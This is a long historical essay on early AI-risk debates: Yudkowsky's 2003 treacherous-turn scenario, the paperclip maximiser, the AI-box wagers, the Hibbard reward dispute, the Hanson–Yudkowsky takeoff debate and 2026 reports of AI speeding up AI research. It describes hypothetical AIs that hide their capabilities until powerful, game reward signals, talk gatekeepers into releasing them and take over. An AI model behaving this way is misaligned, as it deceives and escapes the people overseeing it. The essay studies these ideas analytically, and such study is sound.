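Yudkowsky had found his vocation by reading Vinge's *True Names* collection. In a 1998 comment, he warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms, but he would side with the superintelligences if he had to choose.

Yudkowsky reasoned that he could not work out what was ultimately good but a superintelligence could, so the best thing to do in the meantime was to create one. If it exterminated people, he argued, its reasons would be so compelling that they would agree if they were intelligent enough. This argument depends on moral questions having true answers that a greater mind would find and act on. Yudkowsky noticed this assumption, and wrote that if morality was arbitrary, "I could be suicidally wrong". Vinge felt great sympathy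 with the comment, but observed that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable.

Yudkowsky also argued against giving an AI any fixed goal. He warned that the symbols in an instruction such as "serve humans" may change meaning until "humans" means robots or "serve" means exterminate. He credited this point to Greg Egan and Asimov, which is unusually good evidence that fiction influenced his argument. He concluded that programmers should let an AI reason out its own goals and never try to control it except with "truthful logic".

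Yudkowsky was also in a hurry to build AI. *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Burkhead, 1999) quotes his estimates from March 1999 that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off was 2020, but that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. On those estimates, waiting was dangerous because the war would come first.

In 2000, Yudkowsky still trusted superintelligent minds to reason well about their goals. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), he called it implausible that a transhuman mind would pursue a subgoal that interfered with its main goal, since even simple planning programs could avoid that mistake. In 2001, by then at the Singularity Institute, he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long analysis of how to design a benevolent AI and how its psychology would differ from a human's. One problem it covered, "subgoal stomp", closely resembles the mistake he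 had called implausible in 2000. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI himself, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. By 2006, Yudkowsky could not think offhand of a single positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, although he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

The change from welcoming superintelligence to fearing it took several years. If intelligent minds do not all arrive at the same moral truths, a superintelligence will keep whatever goals it happens to have, and its intelligence will only make it better at achieving them. In a later memoir, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls realizing that natural selection had produced human intelligence without foresight. Evolution is a powerful designer with no morals, so the ability to design things does not guarantee good intentions.

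By early 2003 Yudkowsky was trying to frighten other AI developers. He told Goertzel, on a mailing list about general AI, that he had originally expected his theory to show that AI was difficult to get wrong, but "it's just not true." If it had been true, he wrote, he could have relaxed or worked on ordinary AI development.

Goertzel thought he would learn how to make an AI moral by experimenting with real systems. Yudkowsky answered by imagining a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest, and who therefore builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it cooperates because that serves its interests, and its training seems to be going well. Then it becomes much more intelligent than the programmer expects, and hides this. It offers to design a much better antibiotic if it can experiment with proteins, and a year later it has turned the solar system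 into computing material.

This full account of the treacherous turn appeared eleven years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Each step follows from a mistake a sensible programmer might make.

Goertzel agreed that such a failure could happen, but had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings to support even a rough estimate of its likelihood. Yudkowsky replied that his conclusion rested on a "vast body of unpublished theory", and that Goertzel would have to decide how far to trust it. This kind of complaint dated back to at least March 2001, when Yudkowsky said that a person could go so far beyond his critics that he was more likely than they were to find his own mistakes. Greg Burch (2001) answered in *Re: ENTROPIAN ALERT!* that this might be true, but that in practice nobody could tell it apart from the sense of invincibility that paranoids and religious fundamentalists feel. The difficulty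 was real for other members of the list, because the most alarming claims were also the hardest for them to check.

### Who thought of the paperclips

The best-known threat model of the period is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of its only goal, making paperclips. It later became the premise of an online game. The earliest known example is in a message of 11 March 2003, in which Yudkowsky mentioned in passing to the Extropians an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not present it as a new idea.

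Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips twice, first as an example of an arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have and would resist any attempt to change. In the second example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom still wanted people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it could protect humanity from other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

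Bostrom presented the paper at a conference that began in Baden-Baden on 28 July 2003. Saved copies of his website show that he put it online between 29 July and 5 August. Yudkowsky's date is therefore more than four months earlier. But authors usually submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written the passage before March. He cited Yudkowsky on two other points but credited nobody for the paperclips.

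Yudkowsky believes he was first, and remembers an even earlier message about tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without success. Searches of the Extropians and SL4 archives have found nothing earlier than March 2003, but such searches can miss messages. One dated the first SL4 discussion of the idea to June 2004, although Yudkowsky (2004) had already asked what else could matter to "a mind that only wants paperclips" in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, sent on 15 February that year.

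The idea behind the example is older than either text. In 1970, Good raised the possibility of a superintelligence with a pointless goal. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Bostrom wrote that he saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. In his 2003 paper, the programmers build the machine by mistake, which removes that difficulty.

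LessWrong's old wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom with the idea. Editors later credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and then Yudkowsky's message on the Extropians list. They also replaced the paperclips with "squiggles" because they thought many readers had misunderstood the lesson.

In Bostrom's version, people give the machine a bad goal. According to the revised entry, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the machine one goal and its internal processes settle on another, which looks completely arbitrary to the people. Programmers can guard against the problem Bostrom describes by choosing the goal more carefully, but in Yudkowsky's version even a perfect choice may fail, because the machine may end up with a different goal.

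It is unclear from the early messages which lesson Yudkowsky had in mind. His March 2003 phrase does not indicate how the machine got its goal. In February 2004 he remarked that people who want something besides paperclips should not build a paperclip optimiser, which fits the first account somewhat better.

On either account, the example differs from the fiction list members had read. The machine has no malice and hardly any personality, and nobody defeats it. But like the machines in the older novels, it is a single, immensely powerful agent with one aim.

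### The AI-box wagers

Members of the lists repeatedly debated whether people could contain a dangerous AI by keeping it on an isolated computer and only talking to it. Vinge had argued in 1993 that confinement would fail. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) opens with a script of the usual argument, in which one speaker insists that he could always say no, whatever the machine told him, and the other offers him a bet.

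Yudkowsky played the AI, and someone who believed an AI could be confined played its gatekeeper. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky had to pay if the gatekeeper did not let him out. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake.

Those two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for future games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. He also can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words, because the gatekeeper must choose to release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and may not set impossible tests. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has provided one, and the game continues as if he had. Otherwise the gatekeeper may resist however he likes, even by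 being illogical or dropping out of character.

Neither player in the AI-box experiment may ever reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. A list member using the name Zero Powers asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, refused, arguing that readers would only say the arguments would not have convinced them, and added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". Hal Finney suggested letting other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer him reasons to refuse. Finney's reasoning was that readers could then see how firmly the gatekeeper had made up his mind, and would be more impressed if he changed it.

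Without the transcripts, nobody can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. They may have heard an argument that would persuade almost anyone, or they may have been tired or caught up in the role. Someone who took AI risk seriously might even have let the AI out to help publicise the danger, giving up only $10 or $20 in winnings. The gatekeepers were also not typical, since Yudkowsky would play only people who advocated confinement and said they could not imagine changing their minds.

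Yudkowsky later said that he played three more games against people who offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he succeeded. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, which left him with three wins in five games. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Yudkowsky described the results of his private bet as "strictly anecdotal evidence". A year later, Bostrom cited them in more scientific terms, as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a superintelligence might talk its way out of confinement.

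The wagers became a standard reply to "just keep it contained" because a single counterexample refutes the claim that no argument could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper. If a human can persuade one in two hours, a superintelligence could presumably do it more reliably. The secrecy probably helped too, since people like to guess at an argument they are not allowed to read. But the games tested one gatekeeper with sole power to release the AI, while real engineers could require several people to agree, keep records and limit what each person can do. Yudkowsky suggested trying committees, but said he did not have time to run such complicated games himself.

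### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, shared Yudkowsky's concern about the values of a superintelligence but disagreed about how to supply them. He thought Asimov's laws were hopelessly ambiguous and preferred reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it rewards. He wanted the reward to be human happiness. In a 2001 paper he proposed hard-wiring the machine to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

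By early 2003, Yudkowsky was already arguing with Bill Hibbard about Hibbard's proposal to build machines that value human happiness, which they would learn to recognize from cues such as facial expressions. In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft paper that used the proposal as an example of failure. He warned that a superintelligence that wanted to see smiles might be satisfied with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

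In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario inconsistent because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a human from a smiley face. He also objected that reinforcement learning is a general problem that many algorithms might solve, so the failure of a primitive one did not show that the others would fail. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought every such system must fail, he should show it in general.

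Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. He used the often-told story of an army neural network that was supposed to detect tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy days instead, because the photographs with tanks happened to have been taken on cloudy days. A superintelligence could easily distinguish a smile from a picture of one. But if its training examples included only human smiles and, for contrast, dogs, cats and boats, they would not determine whether a smiley face should count as a smile. He argued that more intelligence would not help, because the examples lacked information about what the programmers wanted.

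Hibbard answered that people mostly agree on how to classify things, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do so. He had dropped the hard-wired recognition by 2004, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise his newer design, in which the machine keeps learning what people count as human and as happy. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw, because a machine whose goal was to hear people agree might build tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" He kept the 2001 example, which he considered clearer for outside readers, but offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal.

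Hibbard's confidence about classification now looks justified. Current AI models have learned from examples to sort pictures and sentences much as people do, and are unlikely to mistake a smiley face for a person. But a machine that understands what people mean by happiness may still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Hibbard assumed that a reward for agreeing with people would produce real agreement, and Yudkowsky was right to ask what would happen if appearing to agree earned the same reward.

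The dispute suggests that these people had not simply absorbed their fears from science fiction. Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws of robotics, and he and Yudkowsky argued mainly about training data and rewards. However, someone who read only Yudkowsky's paper would remember the smiling faces more easily than a footnote.

### Gaps in the archives

Much of the important discussion took place outside the mailing lists. Bostrom was a guest on SL4's chat channel in September 2003, about six weeks after his paper went online, and he and Yudkowsky could also have exchanged ideas in private. The agreement to keep early Extropians messages private covers most of the years when Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky joined the list and first read one another.

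The public record is also uneven. The most convenient record of the open debate in 1998 is a selection of fifteen messages on the website of Hanson, one of the main participants. Yudkowsky's missing paperclip message may be lost, private, or rather different from what he remembers.

The main limitation of an archive is that it contains only what people wrote. It doesn't show whether the arguments persuaded or put off subscribers who never replied, or people who heard the ideas from a subscriber. The investor Peter Thiel's $100,000 donation to the Singularity Institute in February 2006 probably did more for its ideas than any single message, but a list archive is a poor source for his reasons.

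## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on the speed of AI takeoff

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. Their debate was the fullest recorded argument of the period over a single threat model. Ten years earlier, Hanson had tried to get a precise argument for explosive growth from Vinge and his supporters, and he now tried again with Yudkowsky. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free e-book of about 730 pages.

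Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risks would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

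### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky began with the Big Bang. For nine billion years, he wrote, stars that burned longer or brighter than their neighbours did not pass those qualities on to later stars, so improvements did not accumulate. Then a molecule appeared that copied itself. A few copying errors produced better copiers, and later errors built on those. Extrapolating from the previous nine billion years would not have predicted life, because the process that produced change had itself changed.

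Yudkowsky's second precedent was the human brain. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, which is slow, while a person can reject a bad idea in seconds. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all. Yudkowsky also argued that evolution had not needed longer and longer to produce each gain in our ancestors' intelligence. He took this as a sign that intelligence does not become drastically harder to increase near the human level.

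Yudkowsky next argued that some insights, such as writing or the scientific method, make many later discoveries easier, so their value compounds. But humans have always made their discoveries with much the same brain. He therefore distrusted forecasts that computer chips would keep improving at the same steady pace after superintelligence arrived. That pace depends partly on how fast human engineers think. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, progress ought to speed up, and he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't.

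Recursive self-improvement would remove the limit of a fixed brain. Yudkowsky expected it to either fizzle out or explode, since growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly. The AI could also add hardware. He suggested that one AI might take over all the poorly secured computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. In a summary of the scenario, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) wrote that the process might take weeks or even hours.

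The evolutionary evidence supports this case less than it appears to. If language and social life made intelligence more useful to our ancestors, natural selection would have favoured it more strongly over time. Intelligence could then have grown at a steady rate even if each further gain was harder to achieve. Life and human brains are also only two cases, and Yudkowsky picked them because they had transformed the world.

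### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors for money to improve a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the best improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then offered a rough real-world example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought that even seeing modern software would not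 have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better software made the team somewhat more productive but didn't improve their brains, which did most of the thinking. The distinction is fair, but Hanson could answer that an AI's ability might also consist mostly of accumulated knowledge and skills, which no single clever change to the design would supply.

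Hanson expected AI projects to buy, sell and copy one another's work, as other industries do, so a project that cut itself off would fall behind. He argued that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins bring more resources, and less likely to when competitors share standards, need one another's products, or can find out what the leader is doing. The first successful form of life left no trace of any rivals, but farming and industry spread more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski later made a related argument to a wider public, that intelligence belongs to whole societies as well as to individual minds.

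Hanson also based a forecast on the history of economic growth. He divided that history into periods of fairly steady growth and estimated how long the human population or economy took to double in each.

| Way of living | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Speed-up over the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 10,000 | about 900 years | about 280 times |
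| Industry | about 200 | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If another transition came and resembled the last two, the doubling time would shrink by a similar factor, from the present 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's published forecast was shorter, at between a week and a month, and he expected the transition to take a few years at most. He thought the most likely cause was brain emulation, a working computer copy of a scanned human brain, which he guessed was two to six decades away.

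Hanson also expected a fast transition, with an economy that doubled every month and so grew about 4,000-fold in a year. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting many firms and countries to share the growth. Yudkowsky suggested that one of Hanson's posts should have been about "Local vs. Global Takeoff", which describes the disagreement better than speed does. The distinction matters for safety because if one project gets far ahead, the outcome depends on whether its AI has good goals, whereas if thousands of firms advance together, laws, contracts and rivals can still partly constrain each of them.

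Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a curve without explaining what had caused it. He pointed out that house prices had risen for years and then fallen, which had not required a deep change in the economy. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series stopped. Hanson put the chance of that between a quarter and a half, a large allowance for error. Three ways of living give only two speed-up factors, and estimates of population in the distant past are rough.

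### A numerical example

Simple arithmetic illustrates the disagreement. If a first round of improvement adds 1 unit of ability, and each round enables another *k* times as large, the total gain is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on.

| Rounds completed | Total if *k* = 0.5 | Total if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 113 |
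| 20 | 2.00 | 6,649 |

When *k* is 0.5, self-improvement at most doubles the value of the first discovery, but when *k* is 1.5, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, and grows if it leads to slightly more.

Neither man put a number on *k*, but their arguments imply that Yudkowsky expected it to be above 1 for an AI that could redesign itself, while Hanson expected it to be below 1 for any isolated team. Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement among tools "usually run out quickly", and that only the economy as a whole, drawing on everyone's discoveries, could keep improving.

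In 2008 nobody could measure *k* for a self-improving AI, because no program had done much of its own design. The closest example was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new ones, and designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running. Its improvements then tapered off. Hanson's side could cite Eurisko as a case of *k* below 1, while Yudkowsky's could reply that it was too primitive to be evidence. The history of human technology was no better as a test, because human brains had stayed the same throughout.

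The sum also leaves out changes in *k* and the length of each round. An AI might begin with easy improvements at a *k* of 1.5 and fall below 1 as they ran out. If each round takes an hour, the AI would reach the last row of the table within a day, but if each takes a year, people would have two decades to react. Someone could therefore be right about *k* and badly wrong about the speed of takeoff.

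### Arguing on a blog

Hanson published posts on 12, 13, 15, 16 and 18 November, and Yudkowsky began his replies on the 18th. Each could answer the other within a day, and readers could comment on every post. Two guests, Carl Shulman and James Miller, also contributed posts.

The speed of the exchange helped clear up small misunderstandings that would have taken months to resolve in a journal. When Hanson used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation that lets one competitor dominate, Yudkowsky complained that a very powerful mind could be friendly in his sense of the word. Hanson reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every condition on Hanson's list and proposed more, many of which Hanson added.

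The debate handled larger questions less well, because the blog had no referee who could insist on an answer. On 18 November Hanson said it was about time for Yudkowsky to reveal the analysis behind his belief that a single machine might suddenly take over the world. The next day Yudkowsky posted a history of the universe up to the first replicator. He reasonably wanted to establish agreement about the past before discussing the future, but this postponed the main argument. Dozens of posts later, near the end of the debate, Hanson published "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky's next post was "What I Think, If Not Why".

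Hanson and Yudkowsky also had no agreed way to test their claims. Hanson had suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates, and Yudkowsky admitted he had "never thought of that at all". He believed that for something truly new, one could only trace the causes and draw loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up. Hanson preferred ideas that economists had already used successfully on many other subjects, and thought Yudkowsky needed to show that his own inventions were reliable. Since they disagreed about what counted as evidence, each could go on posting examples that the other found irrelevant. Readers could see in unusual detail where the two disagreed, but got very little help in deciding who was right.

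### Later rounds

According to LessWrong, the two men debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. This time they debated a definite proposition, that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards. Hanson noted that contrarians usually win such contests. Both sides lost votes, so the debate seems to have left more people undecided than converted.

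In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky moved partway towards Hanson's method. Five years earlier, it had not occurred to him that his view should produce numbers. The paper examines what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its thinking in becoming a better thinker, the question that *k* stands for, and discusses evidence from human evolution, the improvement of computer chips and the history of chess programs. As a next step, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves formally and state which ones it thought history had already ruled out. The paper did not carry out this test, and the question remained open.

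Some outsiders doubted the two men's shared assumption that superintelligence was plausible. When the e-book appeared, a blogger on the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places at once, but was surprised that he found the idea plausible. The blogger argued that people can imagine someone who becomes clever enough to make himself cleverer without end, but that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination.

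Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017 in "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate". Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go without studying human games, and within three days it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this against Hanson because the program had not needed a stock of human knowledge or parts from other projects. The result was good evidence that a simple method can learn very fast in one domain, but poor evidence about recursive self-improvement, since AlphaGo Zero improved its play and not its own design.

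### The question in late 2026

The AI that companies built fits neither man's expectations well. In 2008 they had discussed writing machine intelligence by hand and emulating a brain. Today's systems are instead huge networks that learn from data, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged that they became general sooner than the view he defended against Hanson would suggest. But AI now does a substantial share of AI research, so researchers can look for the feedback directly for the first time.

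Google's two public accounts of how much AI is speeding up its AI research differ. In October 2026, a safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and added that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), AI systems there help design, tune and debug their successors, and the company released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

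These statements may both be true. AI can help with many parts of a project without speeding up the whole, because the slowest part limits the pace, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs without people. The statements were also made in different settings, and a company has reason to be more cautious about claiming acceleration in a safety report than when explaining a successful run of products.

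The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from another company, Anthropic, where the evaluation group METR had unusual access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change. Outsiders cannot check all the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

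In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which did not speed up, so better methods must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour must have become four to nine times as productive, because its productivity has to rise with the square of the rate of discovery. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people make them faster, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to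 superintelligence within a year.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether each gain in AI would further increase the pace of progress, as an intelligence explosion requires. A tool that makes everybody twice as productive raises the pace only once, and progress then continues at the new rate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into stages and assesses the new evidence on each. More capable AI clearly supplies much more research labour than he had expected. He is less sure that extra labour can keep producing progress without more computing power for experiments. The twofold speed-up is evidence against the most extreme version of that worry, but not against a limit at several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

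Other forecasters are further apart. Mowshowitz expects that AI may be able to take over its own development in 2027, and was surprised only that so many others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The science fiction novelist Ramez Naam argues against an imminent "foom" in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which he wrote before METR's assessment appeared. According to a summary on the site Mentat, Google DeepMind researchers argued in June that a sudden jump by one self-improving system was unlikely, but they would not rule out runaway acceleration.

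As in 2008, there is no agreed way to measure the loop. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in March that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, might not reflect how far companies had automated their research. They proposed other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. Outside AI research, METR (2026) found in *How much has discovery accelerated?* that the discovery of security flaws had risen sharply and mathematics had accelerated somewhat, but the discovery of better optimisations had not changed dramatically. METR counted only public results, so it could have missed discoveries that companies had not disclosed.

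Hanson has done better so far on whether one project will leave the rest behind. Several companies report that AI is helping their research, but none has pulled away from the others as UberTool would. His explanation, that information leaks, also has some support from Anthropic, which told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But UberTool's plan also included this kind of secrecy. Companies now use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a growing lead could stay hidden for some time.

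## How LessWrong's rules and habits affected which arguments lasted

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog with two main writers. LessWrong, which opened in February 2009, let anyone with a few points of reputation publish a post, and readers could vote on posts and comments. These rules, and the habits that developed around them, affected which accounts of AI risk newcomers saw first and which objections got an answer.

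### The founding essays

Members told newcomers to read the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, evolution and AI that Yudkowsky had written mostly for Overcoming Bias. In 2011 volunteers went through the essays again in order, one a day, and held a new discussion of each under the label *SEQ RERUN*.

The shared reading saved a lot of repetition. Members who had finished it already knew the argument that an AI would not have human motives by default, and could move on to harder questions. The reading favored the threat model of a powerful agent with a badly chosen goal, because the essays develop it at length. They give much less space to misuse or to competition between firms, so members who worried about those had to make the case almost from the beginning.

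Supporters of the Singularity Institute could also answer an objection by telling the critic to read LessWrong. In 2010 Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who had argued with Yudkowsky on the mailing lists, described a typical conversation. He would ask why his AI would kill everyone, and a supporter would tell him that the argument was complicated but that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. Goertzel would reply that he had read it and ask whether there was a systematic version. The supporter would say that nobody had found the time to write one.

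### Votes

In June 2009 a member proposed rebuilding Eurisko, Lenat's program that revised its own rules. Yudkowsky's comment urging caution was rated highest, so anyone who opened the thread hoping to join the project saw the argument against it first.

Scores are hard to interpret as evidence of bias. A 2022 post that disputed the forum's rule against arguing from fiction had a score of minus 12, but readers may have disliked its reasoning more than its conclusion. People who found the whole subject absurd also usually left without voting, so a high score showed that an argument had persuaded the regulars but was little evidence of what anyone else thought.

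### A shared vocabulary

Members had a useful test for verbal confusion, called "tabooing" a word, which meant restating a claim without that word. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* applied the test to a proposal to build AI as a tool, which only makes suggestions, instead of an agent, which acts. Its question was what differs inside the machine between a tool ordered to reach a goal and an agent programmed with the same goal.

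The post raised a good question that defenders of tool AI needed to answer, but it also repeated a definition of intelligence that was common on the forum, the ability to work out how to steer reality in particular directions. A route planner meets this definition without having goals of its own, yet the word "steer" more readily suggests something that has them. Members who thought in these terms could easily assume that a very capable AI would have its own goals, and anyone who objected had to dispute the wording before they could dispute the forecast.

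Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made a similar complaint about AI safety research in general. He objects to an "unexamined assumption" that every sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Animals have a single viewpoint and a drive to survive because evolution selected for these traits, and AI systems do not have that history. The forum's vocabulary probably helped preserve the assumption.

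### Thought experiments and expected value

Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people therefore has the same expected value as saving 7,000 people for certain, and its expected value is far larger if future generations count too.

Carl Shulman, later a guest in the takeoff debate, used this reasoning in a 2007 post. He had concluded that an AI with badly specified goals was the greatest existential risk. He argued that the stakes were so much larger than those of vaccine research that even people who thought AI unlikely in the coming decades should put serious effort into studying it. He planned to raise his income and spend most of it on the problem. A user of a forum hostile to the community, blakestacey, has since reposted the piece for ridicule.

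The habit of multiplying a disaster's probability by the harm it would cause favoured threat models that end in extinction, because a smaller disaster has to be far more probable to produce the same expected harm. It also weakened the most common objection, that the whole thing was very unlikely, since a believer could accept that and still calculate a large expected harm. However, a tiny probability is usually a guess, and if the guess is wrong by a factor of a thousand, so is the result. Yudkowsky himself rejected the extreme version of the argument, which he called "Pascal's mugging" after an imaginary mugger who demands five dollars and threatens, almost certainly falsely, to kill an astronomically large number of people if he does not get it.

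### Credentials

Yudkowsky never went to college. In the introduction to Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing and thought it part of his charm. His lack of a college education hardly mattered on LessWrong, where members were supposed to judge an argument on its merits. This allowed a subject that few academics would study to get years of detailed attention.

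The same indifference made the arguments harder to spread outside the site. One reader of Shulman's post was inclined to agree with him but asked for something more rigorous. He wrote that he had forwarded Yudkowsky's essays to other people and that "their informality fails to impress". Members were also slow to treat a lack of expert support as a reason for doubt, which was sensible if experts had not looked at the question but a serious mistake if they had found a flaw.

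### The rule against fictional evidence

The forum's best-known rule about fiction is older than the forum. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Generalization from fictional evidence*, Yudkowsky first named the fallacy in a 2003 talk. Yudkowsky (2007) published the full argument on 16 October 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, where he complained that more than half the people to whom he mentioned advanced AI brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

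Yudkowsky accepted that nobody took these films for prophecy. His first objection was that a storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20.

Another objection is that somebody who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all the work of forecasting. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If the world of *The Matrix* is one scenario among 2¹⁰⁰, it takes 98 bits to narrow the field to four and only two more to pick it out. Nearly all the effort therefore goes into deciding which scenarios deserve consideration. Starting with the film also focuses the conversation on who would win a war against robot armies, and leaves out how many different kinds of mind an AI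 could have.

Yudkowsky included a lapse of his own. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much smarter. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He could properly say that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way, which was weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

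More than a hundred later posts and comments link to the essay, but writers on the forum kept teaching through parables, dialogues and imaginary machines, many of which are open to the same objections. Like a film, the paperclip maximiser describes a single future without giving probabilities, and it is at least as easy to remember. Many years later, Yudkowsky published a fictional dialogue that he said was best read as nonfiction, and a commenter accused him of generalising from fictional evidence himself.

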